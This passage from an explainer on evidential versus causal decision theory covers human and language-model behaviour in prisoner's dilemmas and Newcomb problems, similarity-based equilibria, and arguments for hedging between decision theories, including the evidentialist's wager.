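| Nothing about the partner's move | 37% |

In a quarter of the sets, the student defected after learning either move but cooperated when the move was unknown. An evidentialist would do this if she thought her partner was enough like her. Once she knows her partner's move, her own choice gives her no evidence about it, so she defects. When she doesn't know the move, EDT with these payoffs recommends cooperating if the chance that the two choices match is above 57%.

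However, people show a similar pattern when nothing depends on another person's reasoning. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. 54% of those who imagined they had passed would buy it, as would 57% of those who imagined they had failed. Only 32% of those who didn't yet know the result would buy it, and 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they found out. Buying a holiday isn't evidence of having passed an exam. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people often fail to think through each possibility when they don't know which one is true. A student who doesn't know the partner's move may therefore notice that mutual cooperation is best for both, without working out that defecting pays more whatever the partner does.

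Shafir and Tversky also suggested that some people act as if they could influence their partner without really believing they could, and called this quasi-magical thinking. Moral motives may also matter. Some students probably wanted to repay cooperation, since they cooperated more often with partners who had cooperated than with those who had defected. Others may have been willing to take a chance on a stranger until they learned what the stranger had done.

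The same difficulties apply to the pair's Newcomb experiment, in which 65% of 40 students took one box. The sure prize was $20, the other box held $250 or nothing, and the students heard that the computer program had predicted about 85% of people correctly. EDT recommends one-boxing with these prizes whenever the program's accuracy is above 54%. But CDT also recommends it to anyone who thinks there is more than an 8% chance that the experimenters will change the box's contents after the choice, and students in psychology experiments have good reason to be suspicious. Also, $20 is not much to give up to avoid the regret of finding the box empty.

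### When the players may be copies

Unlike two people, two AI agents may be exact copies running the same model. Even so, they won't always make the same choice, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Suppose an agent knows that its model cooperates in 90% of runs. Its copy is then 90% likely to cooperate whatever the agent does in this run, so defecting is worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7. EDT therefore recommends defecting, even though the partner is an exact copy.

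The recommendation changes if the model is uncertain how often it cooperates. Suppose it assigns equal probability to cooperating in 90% of runs and in 10%. Cooperating is evidence for the higher rate, so the copy is 82% likely to cooperate if the model cooperates and 18% likely if it defects. The expected payoff is 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for defecting. An agent choosing one policy for itself and its copy would always cooperate, whether or not it knew its rate, because mutual cooperation gives each of them 3.

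In practice, models that know nothing about their partners usually defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently do so in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. Several research groups have since studied how models behave when they have some reason to think their partners are like them.

### Nine models and a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test, in which nine language models played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got nothing. Each model was told to maximise its own points and was given a score for how similarly it and the other agent reasoned about the same strategic problem. The score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten,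 and the model was told that both agents could see it. At this stage the scores weren't based on any measurement. Each model answered ten times at each similarity level, giving a probability for each move.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Rises from 0% to 100%, with a sudden switch |
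| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every level and rises slowly |

The six models in the first two rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected essentially every time.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the differences. Kundu and colleagues had another model label the arguments in it. Every model treated maximising its own payoff as important at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. So the models that cooperated generally presented cooperation as the best way to earn points for themselves.

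GPT 5.4 mini instead used the similarity to argue that both players would defect, since defecting was dominant for both and they reasoned the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave this argument and sometimes an evidential one. In one answer at a score of 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. In another at 100%, it argued that an identical partner would also see that defecting was dominant. This second argument may explain why it cooperated less at the highest scores, where it had the most reason to expect its partner to follow the same argument.

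Part of the variation comes from the word "similar". In an early version of the prompt, the models interpreted it in at least three ways, and Kundu and colleagues reworded it. Even with the final wording, a model has to decide what an "80% similar" partner does in the 20% of cases when it doesn't make the same choice as the model. Most often, the models assumed the partner would then defect, which makes cooperating better when the similarity score is above 50%. A few assumed the partner would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds would be 1/3 and 5/7, so a score between them would favor cooperating under the first assumption and defecting under the second.

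### An equilibrium for similar agents

Kundu and colleagues turned the more common reading into a theory. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The new theory drops the assumption that the others keep theirs. If a player considers changing from strategy s to strategy s′, she expects a similar partner to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to stay with s. For two players, s is a similarity equilibrium if

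u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b × s′ + (1 − b) × s), for every alternative s′

where u gives the player's expected payoff from her own strategy, listed first, and her partner's.

If b is 0, the partner never joins in the change, and the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the partner always joins in, and the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for both, as Hofstadter's superrational players do. Between these limits, the prisoner's dilemma in the experiment works as follows:

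1. Suppose both players defect and get 1 each. A player who switches to cooperating expects 2b, which is better if b is above one half.
2. Suppose both cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switches to defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is better if b is below one half.

The only equilibrium is therefore mutual cooperation when b is above 1/2 and mutual defection when it is below. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the change is gradual. The players always defect if b is at most 1/4, randomise if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3.

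Under the theory, each player's equilibrium payoff in a symmetric two-player game falls short of the payoff from the best shared strategy by at most (1 − b) times the range of possible payoffs. If payoffs run from 0 to 3 and b is 95%, each player loses at most 0.15. But some games have no equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give an example with three moves, similar to rock-paper-scissors, that has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

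The theory predicts some of the models' behaviour well. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and the models behaved much as before. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and a lone defector's payoff from 3 to 6, lowers the threshold to 20%. Raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 10%. With these larger payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply at 50% when it used more reasoning effort.

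The theory's predictions are less accurate with three players. In a public goods game, each player could contribute one unit to a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A contributor gets back half of her own unit and half a unit for each other contributor, so the threshold is again 50%. Yet Claude never cooperated, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity. The low rates may come from reasoning that both partners were unlikely to match at once, although each additional contributor helps by the same amount in this game.

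Kundu and colleagues offer this as a theory of how models behave, not as a theory of how a rational agent should choose. A causalist would reject it as a guide to rational choice.

### Scores with nothing behind them

A similarity score is useful evidence only if it reflects how the partner will choose. To test whether models take this into account, Kundu and colleagues told five of them how the score had supposedly been computed. Some scores came from agreement on expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas, personality tests or Newcomb-like problems. Others came from comparing two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, which give no information about either agent.

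The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when the score was based on random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified those scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. In this experiment, Claude cooperated at high rates from about 60% similarity, whatever the source, and no longer defected at the highest scores. GPT 5.4 mini continued to defect.

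An evidential agent has no reason to behave this way. A coincidence between two sequences of coin tosses doesn't make her partner's move depend any more on hers. She might expect the number to influence other models, but they would then be likely to cooperate whether or not she did, which would give her a reason to defect.

The wording of the prompt may also have encouraged cooperation. It introduced the similarity score as a "twist", which suggests that the score should change the answer. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt gave no score, only a statement that one existed but was unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as measures of difference, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%. An agent that applied evidential reasoning consistently would make the same choice whether the agents were described as 80% similar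 or 20% different.

Finally, the researchers computed real scores for each pair of models and had them play. They used two methods, either measuring how often the models gave the same answers or asking one model to rate its similarity to the other from that model's answers and explanations. An average payoff of 1 means that everyone defected, and 2 means that everyone cooperated:

| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Rating by the models |
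|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers on the exam, so their measured agreement was low and they defected. But when they read each other's explanations, they rated themselves highly similar and cooperated much more. High scores can hurt a model that relies on them. GPT 5.4 mini scored as similar to the others on several tests, but it defects whatever the score, so a partner who cooperates with it gets nothing.

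### Learning about a partner from its behaviour

A model may not need a score if it can judge for itself how its partner will choose. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in 2026. Models sometimes appear to favour copies of themselves, and the experiments separated the effect of a partner being the same model from the effect of its being likely to reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. EDT would recommend this, since a partner's identity matters under EDT only as evidence of what the partner will do. However, different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so models may not all treat correlation alike.

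Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, studied agents that plan ahead by predicting both their own future actions and what they will observe. In simple social dilemmas, these agents consistently settled on stable cooperation, whereas classical game theory predicts mutual defection. Instead of receiving a similarity score, the agents could see either their full history with their partner or how both had played against the same third parties, according to Kundu and colleagues.

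Meulemans and colleagues explain the cooperation with a theoretical "embedded" agent, which treats itself as part of the world it predicts. The agent is unsure how its own decision-making works, so it learns about itself as it deliberates. If its partner has behaved as it does, the agent can take its own inclination to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too. The agent in the earlier example, which didn't know how often it cooperated, reasoned the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by many of the same researchers, gives the mathematics and proves that in repeated games such agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does best given what it believes about itself and the others together.

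This is consistent with the finding that models nearly always defect in one-off games, because a model with no history and no score has little evidence that its partner is like it. A history also gives agents other reasons to cooperate, such as expecting a partner to repay cooperation later. The one-off games with scores exclude those reasons, while the experiments with histories show that models can find evidence of similarity without a researcher pointing it out.

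### What models say about decision theory

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues, 2024) poses questions about decision problems rather than having respondents play games. Its capability questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what EDT recommends in a given story. Its attitude questions ask what one should do, or which argument is better, when EDT and CDT disagree.

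The researchers found that models that scored higher on the capability questions tended to favour EDT more in their answers to the attitude questions. One possible explanation is that all models lean towards EDT and the stronger ones are better at working out what it recommends. To test this, they compared answers about the same scenario and accounted for how well each model understood it. A model's general capability still helped to predict whether it would favour EDT.

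Anthropic found the same relationship when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, and reported it in the system card released with the model in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeated the result in June. In later tests with the question set, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT was about 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all the models tested. Nobody knows the cause. Models may have learned to reject CDT from online discussions that favour one-boxing, or from training in which they interact with other agents. Neither this trend nor the specialists' preference for two-boxing shows whether EDT or CDT is correct.

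It is also unclear how strongly these models favour EDT in particular. EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, and models asked directly which theory they prefer typically choose FDT or UDT. Emery Cooper found that some of the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT were poor tests of its attitude. One question was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a program will produce an agent that leans towards CDT. Opus answered no every time, which counted as support for CDT, though an evidentialist could easily give the same answer. On a question equivalent to the smoking lesion, Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, whereas Cooper thinks both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking.

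A model's stated view may be a poor guide to what it would do. Kundu and colleagues gave Oesterheld's questions to five of their models, but used the answers only to compute similarity scores and didn't check whether models that favoured EDT cooperated more. Their games also used imaginary points, so the results show what a model chooses in a simple written exercise, not what it would do as an agent with a real task. Stated views can also change with the wording of the question. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

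## What if the agent is unsure which decision theory is right?

Language models increasingly favour EDT and most specialists favour two-boxing, but neither fact settles which theory is correct. An agent may be unsure about the theory as well as the link between its choice and the outcome. These doubts are easy to confuse because either can lead someone to take one box. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents. But if they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take one, because they couldn't rule out that their choice influenced the contents. Their doubt is about the facts, and finding a trapdoor would resolve it.

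An example of Nozick's can illustrate a different kind of doubt. Joe doesn't know whether his father is Stu, who died of an inherited disease, or Tom, who didn't. The disease is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe wants to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom is his father and that he won't get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason. Joe might accept everything Nozick says about the genetics and still be only 90% sure that he should ignore the evidence his choice gives him.

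### Weighting the theories

Joe could hedge, giving each theory a say in proportion to his credence in it:

Hedged value of A = P(EDT) × (EDT value of A) + P(CDT) × (CDT value of A)

Nozick proposed a weighted sum like this in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He thought that both theories have force, and his weights measure how much force each has, not the agent's credence in it. MacAskill's *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016) instead treats the agent as uncertain which theory is right, so she hedges between theories as she would between weather forecasts.

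In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under CDT. Let t be the agent's credence in EDT, with the rest in CDT. Hedging recommends one-boxing when

t × $979,000 > (1 − t) × $1,000

This is true when t is above about 0.102%, which is also how confident an evidential agent had to be that a 99% accurate predictor existed. The thresholds match because both theories count the visible $1,000, while only EDT counts the link. An agent with both doubts can therefore multiply them. If q is her credence that there is a predictor of accuracy p, and she is sure that her choice has no causal influence on the box, she should take one box when

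t × q × (2p − 1) > 0.001

With 10% credence in EDT and 10% credence in a 90% accurate predictor, the left side is 0.008, eight times the threshold.

### Do intuitions follow the stakes?

MacAskill argues that hedging explains why people side with CDT in some cases and EDT in others. On the earlier figures for the smoking lesion, smoking is better by 1 under CDT, while under EDT, if Susan knows nothing about her own desires, abstaining is better by 0.57. In the button case, pressing is better by 4.5 under CDT, but refraining is better by 94.5 under EDT. Anyone whose credence in EDT is between about 5% and 63% should therefore smoke and not press the button, which is what most people recommend.

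MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, support hedging with a pair of cases in which the stakes are more extreme. Each dose of a cure saves one life, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects one-boxing:

| | Opaque box, if filled | Transparent box | Gain from one-boxing under EDT | Gain from two-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | A million doses | A stick of gum | Almost a million lives | A stick of gum |
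| Second case | A million doses and a stick of gum | A million doses | A stick of gum | A million lives |

EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, and CDT recommends two-boxing in both. But many people would take one box in the first case, to avoid risking a million lives for some gum, and both boxes in the second for the same reason. Hedging between the two theories gives that pair of answers, but neither theory does on its own.

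MacAskill outlined the idea online as wdmacaskill in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (2013), and Yudkowsky replied with another explanation. He suggested that people can't make themselves completely certain of the predictor's accuracy, even in imagination. With such lopsided prizes, a tiny doubt can change what a theory recommends. If the gum is worth a millionth of a life, EDT recommends one-boxing in the second case only if the predictor errs less than about once in two trillion times, so with any realistic predictor it recommends taking both boxes. In the first case, CDT recommends one-boxing to anyone who gives more than a one-in-a-trillion chance to a hidden causal channel. Doubt about the facts could therefore produce both intuitions without any doubt about the theories.

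A fairer test would replace the gum with 10,000 doses and make the predictor 99.9% accurate. In the second case, one-boxing would then be better by about 8,000 lives under EDT, and two-boxing would be better by a million under CDT. In the first case, a causal agent would need more than 1% credence in a causal channel before taking one box. If people still gave different answers, doubt about the set-up would be a less convincing explanation. MacAskill and colleagues also found in a study that people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. That fits their account, but it also fits Yudkowsky's, because larger stakes increase the influence of a small suspicion about the set-up.

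Even if hedging explains the intuitions, it doesn't favour EDT as a theory. MacAskill used it to argue for CDT. If a tiny credence in EDT is enough to make one-boxing sensible, the feeling that one should take one box is weak evidence that EDT is true. An agent can consistently think CDT is probably correct and still act as EDT recommends.

### The evidentialist's wager

The 2021 paper turns this into a general argument for acting on correlations. It has three premises:

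1. Well-informed philosophers disagree about EDT and CDT, so nobody should be close to certain of CDT.
2. Many other agents face similar decisions and reason somewhat alike, which raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.
3. An agent who is unsure which theory is correct should hedge.

The main example is a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected numbers of lives saved under EDT are:

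One-boxing: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1

One-boxing is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, and two-boxing is better by one life under CDT. An agent who hedges should take one box if her credence in EDT is above about 10%, considering only her own boxes.

If her credence in EDT is only 1%, the weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives for one-boxing and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives for two-boxing, so two-boxing is favored. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as large for the weighted stakes to be equal.

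Correlated agents can supply the difference. Suppose that her one-boxing raises the probability that another agent in the same position will one-box by one percentage point. This is worth 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to her under EDT. The required total is 8.8 × 11.25 = 99 lives, and her own boxes provide 8.8 of them, so the number of other agents needed is

(99 − 8.8) / 0.088 = 1,025

With exactly 1,025 such agents, the two acts are equally good, and with any more she should one-box. Under CDT, the difference between the acts is still only the one extra dose, because her choice doesn't influence what the others do.

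How many such agents there are is an empirical question, and MacAskill and colleagues admit it is a difficult one. They cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10^16 human lives of normal length in the future. If one in a million of those people faced a similar choice, there would be ten billion of them, and her choice would have to shift the probability of each one's choice by only about a billionth. Even someone who rejects these numbers must accept the odd consequence that beliefs about people in the far future can affect whether the agent should take a box today.

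The wager applies only to an agent who cares about what the others achieve. A player who wants money for herself gains nothing when strangers find full boxes, so her stakes under EDT don't change. That is why the example uses medicine. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that a moral decision-maker can't ignore distant effects as a selfish one can, because on any plausible moral view a life counts for as much far away as nearby.

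MacAskill and colleagues think the argument also works for someone unsure between CDT and FDT. But the stakes are harder to estimate in that case. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, an essay sympathetic to the wager, points out that FDT has no clear formal statement, so it is uncertain how far the theory applies to agents who are merely similar. EDT, by contrast, counts a one-point shift regardless of what produces it.

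### Can one scale hold both theories?

Hedging makes sense only if a gain under EDT can be compared with a gain under CDT. Such comparisons are difficult in ethics. Someone torn between maximising welfare and respecting rights has no obvious way to say how many lives saved would equal one right violated. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is much easier here because EDT and CDT agree about what is valuable and disagree only about which probabilities to use. A life saved can therefore count the same under both theories.

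One objection is that this scale favours EDT from the start. A similar problem arises with the total and average views of welfare. If we set the scale so that both views give a benefit the same importance in a world with one person, then in a world with n people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is n times as important on the total view as on the average view. An agent who hedged between them would almost always follow the total view, which makes the choice of scale look suspicious.

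MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes gives CDT the higher stakes. In their example, a transparent box holds $10,000 for an effective charity and an opaque box may hold $20,000 for it. The agent's evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts and always chooses as she does. He will give his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Two-boxing is better by $10,000 under CDT, while one-boxing is better by $4,800 under EDT. Without the twin, the EDT figure would be $9,600, but his winnings cancel half of that.

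This shows that their scale doesn't guarantee a win for EDT. It doesn't fully answer the worry, because they also argue that cases like the evil twin's are rare, so EDT would nearly always prevail in practice. But changing the scale wouldn't help a causalist much. Even if each life counted a thousand times as much under CDT, the wager would still work with about 1.1 million correlated agents, instead of 1,025.

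### Why not follow the likeliest theory?

An agent could follow the theory she finds most probable without hedging, a rule called My Favourite Theory. MacAskill and colleagues mainly argue against a different view, that an agent ought to do whatever the correct theory recommends, even if she doesn't know which theory that is. They describe a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box may hold $1 million. CDT is indifferent between taking only the opaque box and taking both, while EDT favours one-boxing by $980,000. It therefore seems clear that an agent with 90% credence in CDT should one-box. Yet if CDT is correct, the view that she ought to follow the correct theory would allow her to do either.

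My Favourite Theory has the same difficulty here, because her favourite is CDT, which permits either choice. She could let her second-favourite theory break the tie. But a single cent in the transparent box would remove the tie, and she would have to take both boxes. It is hard to believe that one cent should matter so much to someone who gives EDT a 10% chance of being right.

Another of their examples involves a book sent back from the year 10,000, which explains the correct decision theory so clearly that everyone who reads it is convinced. It costs $5, and the agent will forget its contents after choosing. She would do better not to buy it and to one-box if EDT is correct or two-box if CDT is correct. So if she ought simply to follow the correct theory, she ought not to buy the book. But refusing to spend $5 seems reckless when ten lives are at stake.

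MacAskill and colleagues accept that the empty box and the book show only that what an agent ought to do, in some sense of "ought", depends on her uncertainty about the theories. They think anyone who grants this should plausibly accept hedging too. But it is unclear which sense of "ought" this is. In ethics, one can say that the true moral theory determines what an agent morally ought to do, and that she rationally ought to hedge when she doesn't know which theory is true. EDT and CDT are already theories of what she rationally ought to do, so hedging between them seems to require another kind of rationality.

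### Rules about rules

An agent might also doubt hedging, which is itself a rule. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should you look before you leap?* imagines asking an adviser called Tim what to do when unsure which rule is right. Tim offers a rule for choosing between rules and, when pressed about that one, offers another. These two new rules may conflict, and then Tim has to say which to follow, in a process that seems to have no end.

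The regress can change which choice the wager supports. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in EDT, 10% credence that she should hedge, and 90% credence that she should follow her favourite theory. If she also weights these two rules by her credence in them, EDT gets 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, and she needs about 11,250 correlated agents to justify one-boxing. Another layer of doubt of the same size would raise this to about 113,000. If the layers never end, no finite number of agents is enough. If she instead applies My Favourite Theory at every level, she never hedges.

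MacAskill accepted in 2013 that there is a regress but argued that it isn't vicious. The later paper calls it a major challenge and assumes that a solution exists, so it concludes only that if an agent ought to hedge, she should generally act as EDT recommends. One could stop the regress by insisting that the correct rule applies to her whether or not she believes it. But a causalist could say the same about CDT, and then she would have no reason to hedge in the first place. Nozick's version avoids the problem because his weights don't express uncertainty, though he would need some other way to decide how much weight each theory deserves.

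### Can a tiny credence decide everything?

With ten billion correlated agents and a one-point shift for each, one-boxing is worth about 880 million lives under EDT. Hedging then favors one-boxing for anyone with more than about one-in-a-billion credence in EDT. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that there may be such a wager for any credence above zero. The wager resembles Pascal's mugging, with correlated agents in place of the mugger's promises.

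*ECL potential objections and FAQ* accepts the comparison for someone who is almost certain of CDT and acts on correlations only because of the wager. It expresses discomfort with betting on philosophical views that one finds absurd, but denies that anyone should be so sure of CDT. This seems right, since about a fifth of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey favoured one-boxing. A credence of 1% or 10% in a view that specialists hold is very different from a credence of one in a billion.

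"The Evidentialist's Wager" also distinguishes a tiny credence in evidential decision theory from a tiny link between an agent's choice and each other agent's choice. If a box contains a million balls and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, many weak and partly independent links can make it nearly certain that the agent's choice is correlated with a difference in some other agent's choice. The wager looks Pascalian only if she thinks there is a small chance that all the links exist and a large chance that none do.

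MacAskill suggested that anyone who responds to Pascal's mugging by limiting how much an outcome can count should apply the same limit when hedging between theories. Beyond some point, adding more correlated agents would then no longer raise the stakes. An agent with one-in-a-billion credence in EDT could ignore the wager, while one with 10% credence might still accept it.

### Good twins and evil twins

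The wager assumes that when an agent one-boxes, what she learns about the others is good news overall. Two kinds of agent could make it bad news. An anticorrelated agent is more likely to two-box if she one-boxes. An evil twin tends to choose as she does but wants the opposite of what she wants, so it is bad for her when he succeeds.

Suppose every link is again worth one percentage point and everyone faces the same stakes. Let L be the number of agents whose links bring her good news, minus the number whose links bring her bad news. The advantage of one-boxing under EDT is

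8.8 × (1 + L / 100)

With 1% credence in EDT, hedging favors one-boxing only if L is above 1,025. If L is zero, the others cancel out and only her own boxes matter. If L is below −100, EDT itself recommends two-boxing. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, this last result is consistent with the claim that she should follow EDT, because even someone certain of EDT would then take both boxes. CDT also recommends two-boxing, so she has no need to hedge.

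The wager therefore fails only if L falls between −100 and 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues reply that when there are vast numbers of correlated agents, such a close balance between the two sides would be a striking coincidence. They also expect the good news to outweigh the bad. Wilkinson argues for this by induction. An agent knows many people whose reasoning and desires are somewhat like hers, and hardly any whose choices are systematically opposed to hers. Unless she is in a very unusual position, agents she hasn't met are therefore more likely to be correlated with her than anticorrelated.

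In a later online exchange, a critic objected that the agent doesn't know L. Good and evil twins may be very unlikely to be equally common, but if she has no idea which are more common, the two possibilities cancel in her calculation. The critic thought this was a realistic position, because the universe might favour agents who reason well, and so reason alike, without favouring those who share her values.

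The objection is right that her expectation of L matters, not its true value. But, as with the ordinary and perverse predictors, the two possibilities cancel only if her credences in them are almost equal. Suppose there are ten billion correlated agents and she is sure that one type makes up 60% of them, but not which. L is then either plus or minus two billion. Her expected L exceeds 1,025 if she has more than about 50.00003% credence that good twins are the majority.

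The critic then considered whether EDT might imply that she should investigate which type is more common. Her evil twins would investigate too, and the same discovery would be good news for one type and bad news for the other. After reacting differently, they would no longer reason alike, so her choice would stop being evidence about theirs. On this argument, each type would be correlated only with its own kind, and everyone would one-box. But the argument depends on twins who match perfectly except for their values, and it is less clear what happens when agents are only roughly alike.

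One of the paper's authors gave a simpler answer, that her credences shouldn't be balanced in the first place, and the critic came to accept it. Evolution probably pushes different species towards some of the same values, and the way a mind makes decisions may be connected with what it wants. The author said that evolved beings may mostly agree that happiness is better than suffering, but that there is little reason to expect them to agree about whether to paint a room red or green. The argument therefore supports the wager best when the choice concerns something as widely valued as saving lives.

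An agent may still be unable to give a precise credence. If she can say only that the chance of a good majority is between 49% and 51%, the value of one-boxing under EDT ranges from about −3.5 million to +3.5 million lives. A reader of *ECL potential objections and FAQ* describes a similar case in which an agent gives 10% credence to correlations mattering. An act's value is somewhere between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51 if they matter, and 10^20 if they don't, so its expected value ranges from about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50. Hedging then doesn't clearly favor either choice, because the agent's uncertainty about distant agents outweighs what she knows about her own boxes.

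### If the universe is infinite

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of the agent. That would be enough correlated agents for the wager, but it makes the totals hard to compare. If infinitely many copies each save lives, the total is equally infinite whether each saves ten or one. In ordinary arithmetic with infinities, EDT would therefore be indifferent between the two acts.

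MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by comparing the acts within a region around the agent and letting the region grow. If one act has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size, it is better. The stakes under EDT grow without limit as the region includes more correlated agents, provided they keep outnumbering the anticorrelated ones, while the stakes under CDT stay the same. So for any credence in EDT above zero, one-boxing has the higher expected value once the region is large enough. *On infinite ethics* makes the related point that even people who dislike both the unusual physics and the unusual decision theory can't keep infinities out of their decisions unless their credence in these ideas is exactly zero.

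Under the method of growing regions, moving people around without changing anyone's welfare can change which act ranks higher. This conflicts with the principle that one world is better than another if it contains the same people, nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. Amanda Askell has shown that if we keep this principle and some other plausible assumptions, many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager. Infinite worlds are a problem for CDT too, because in a universe that already contains infinitely many happy lives, saving one more doesn't increase the total.
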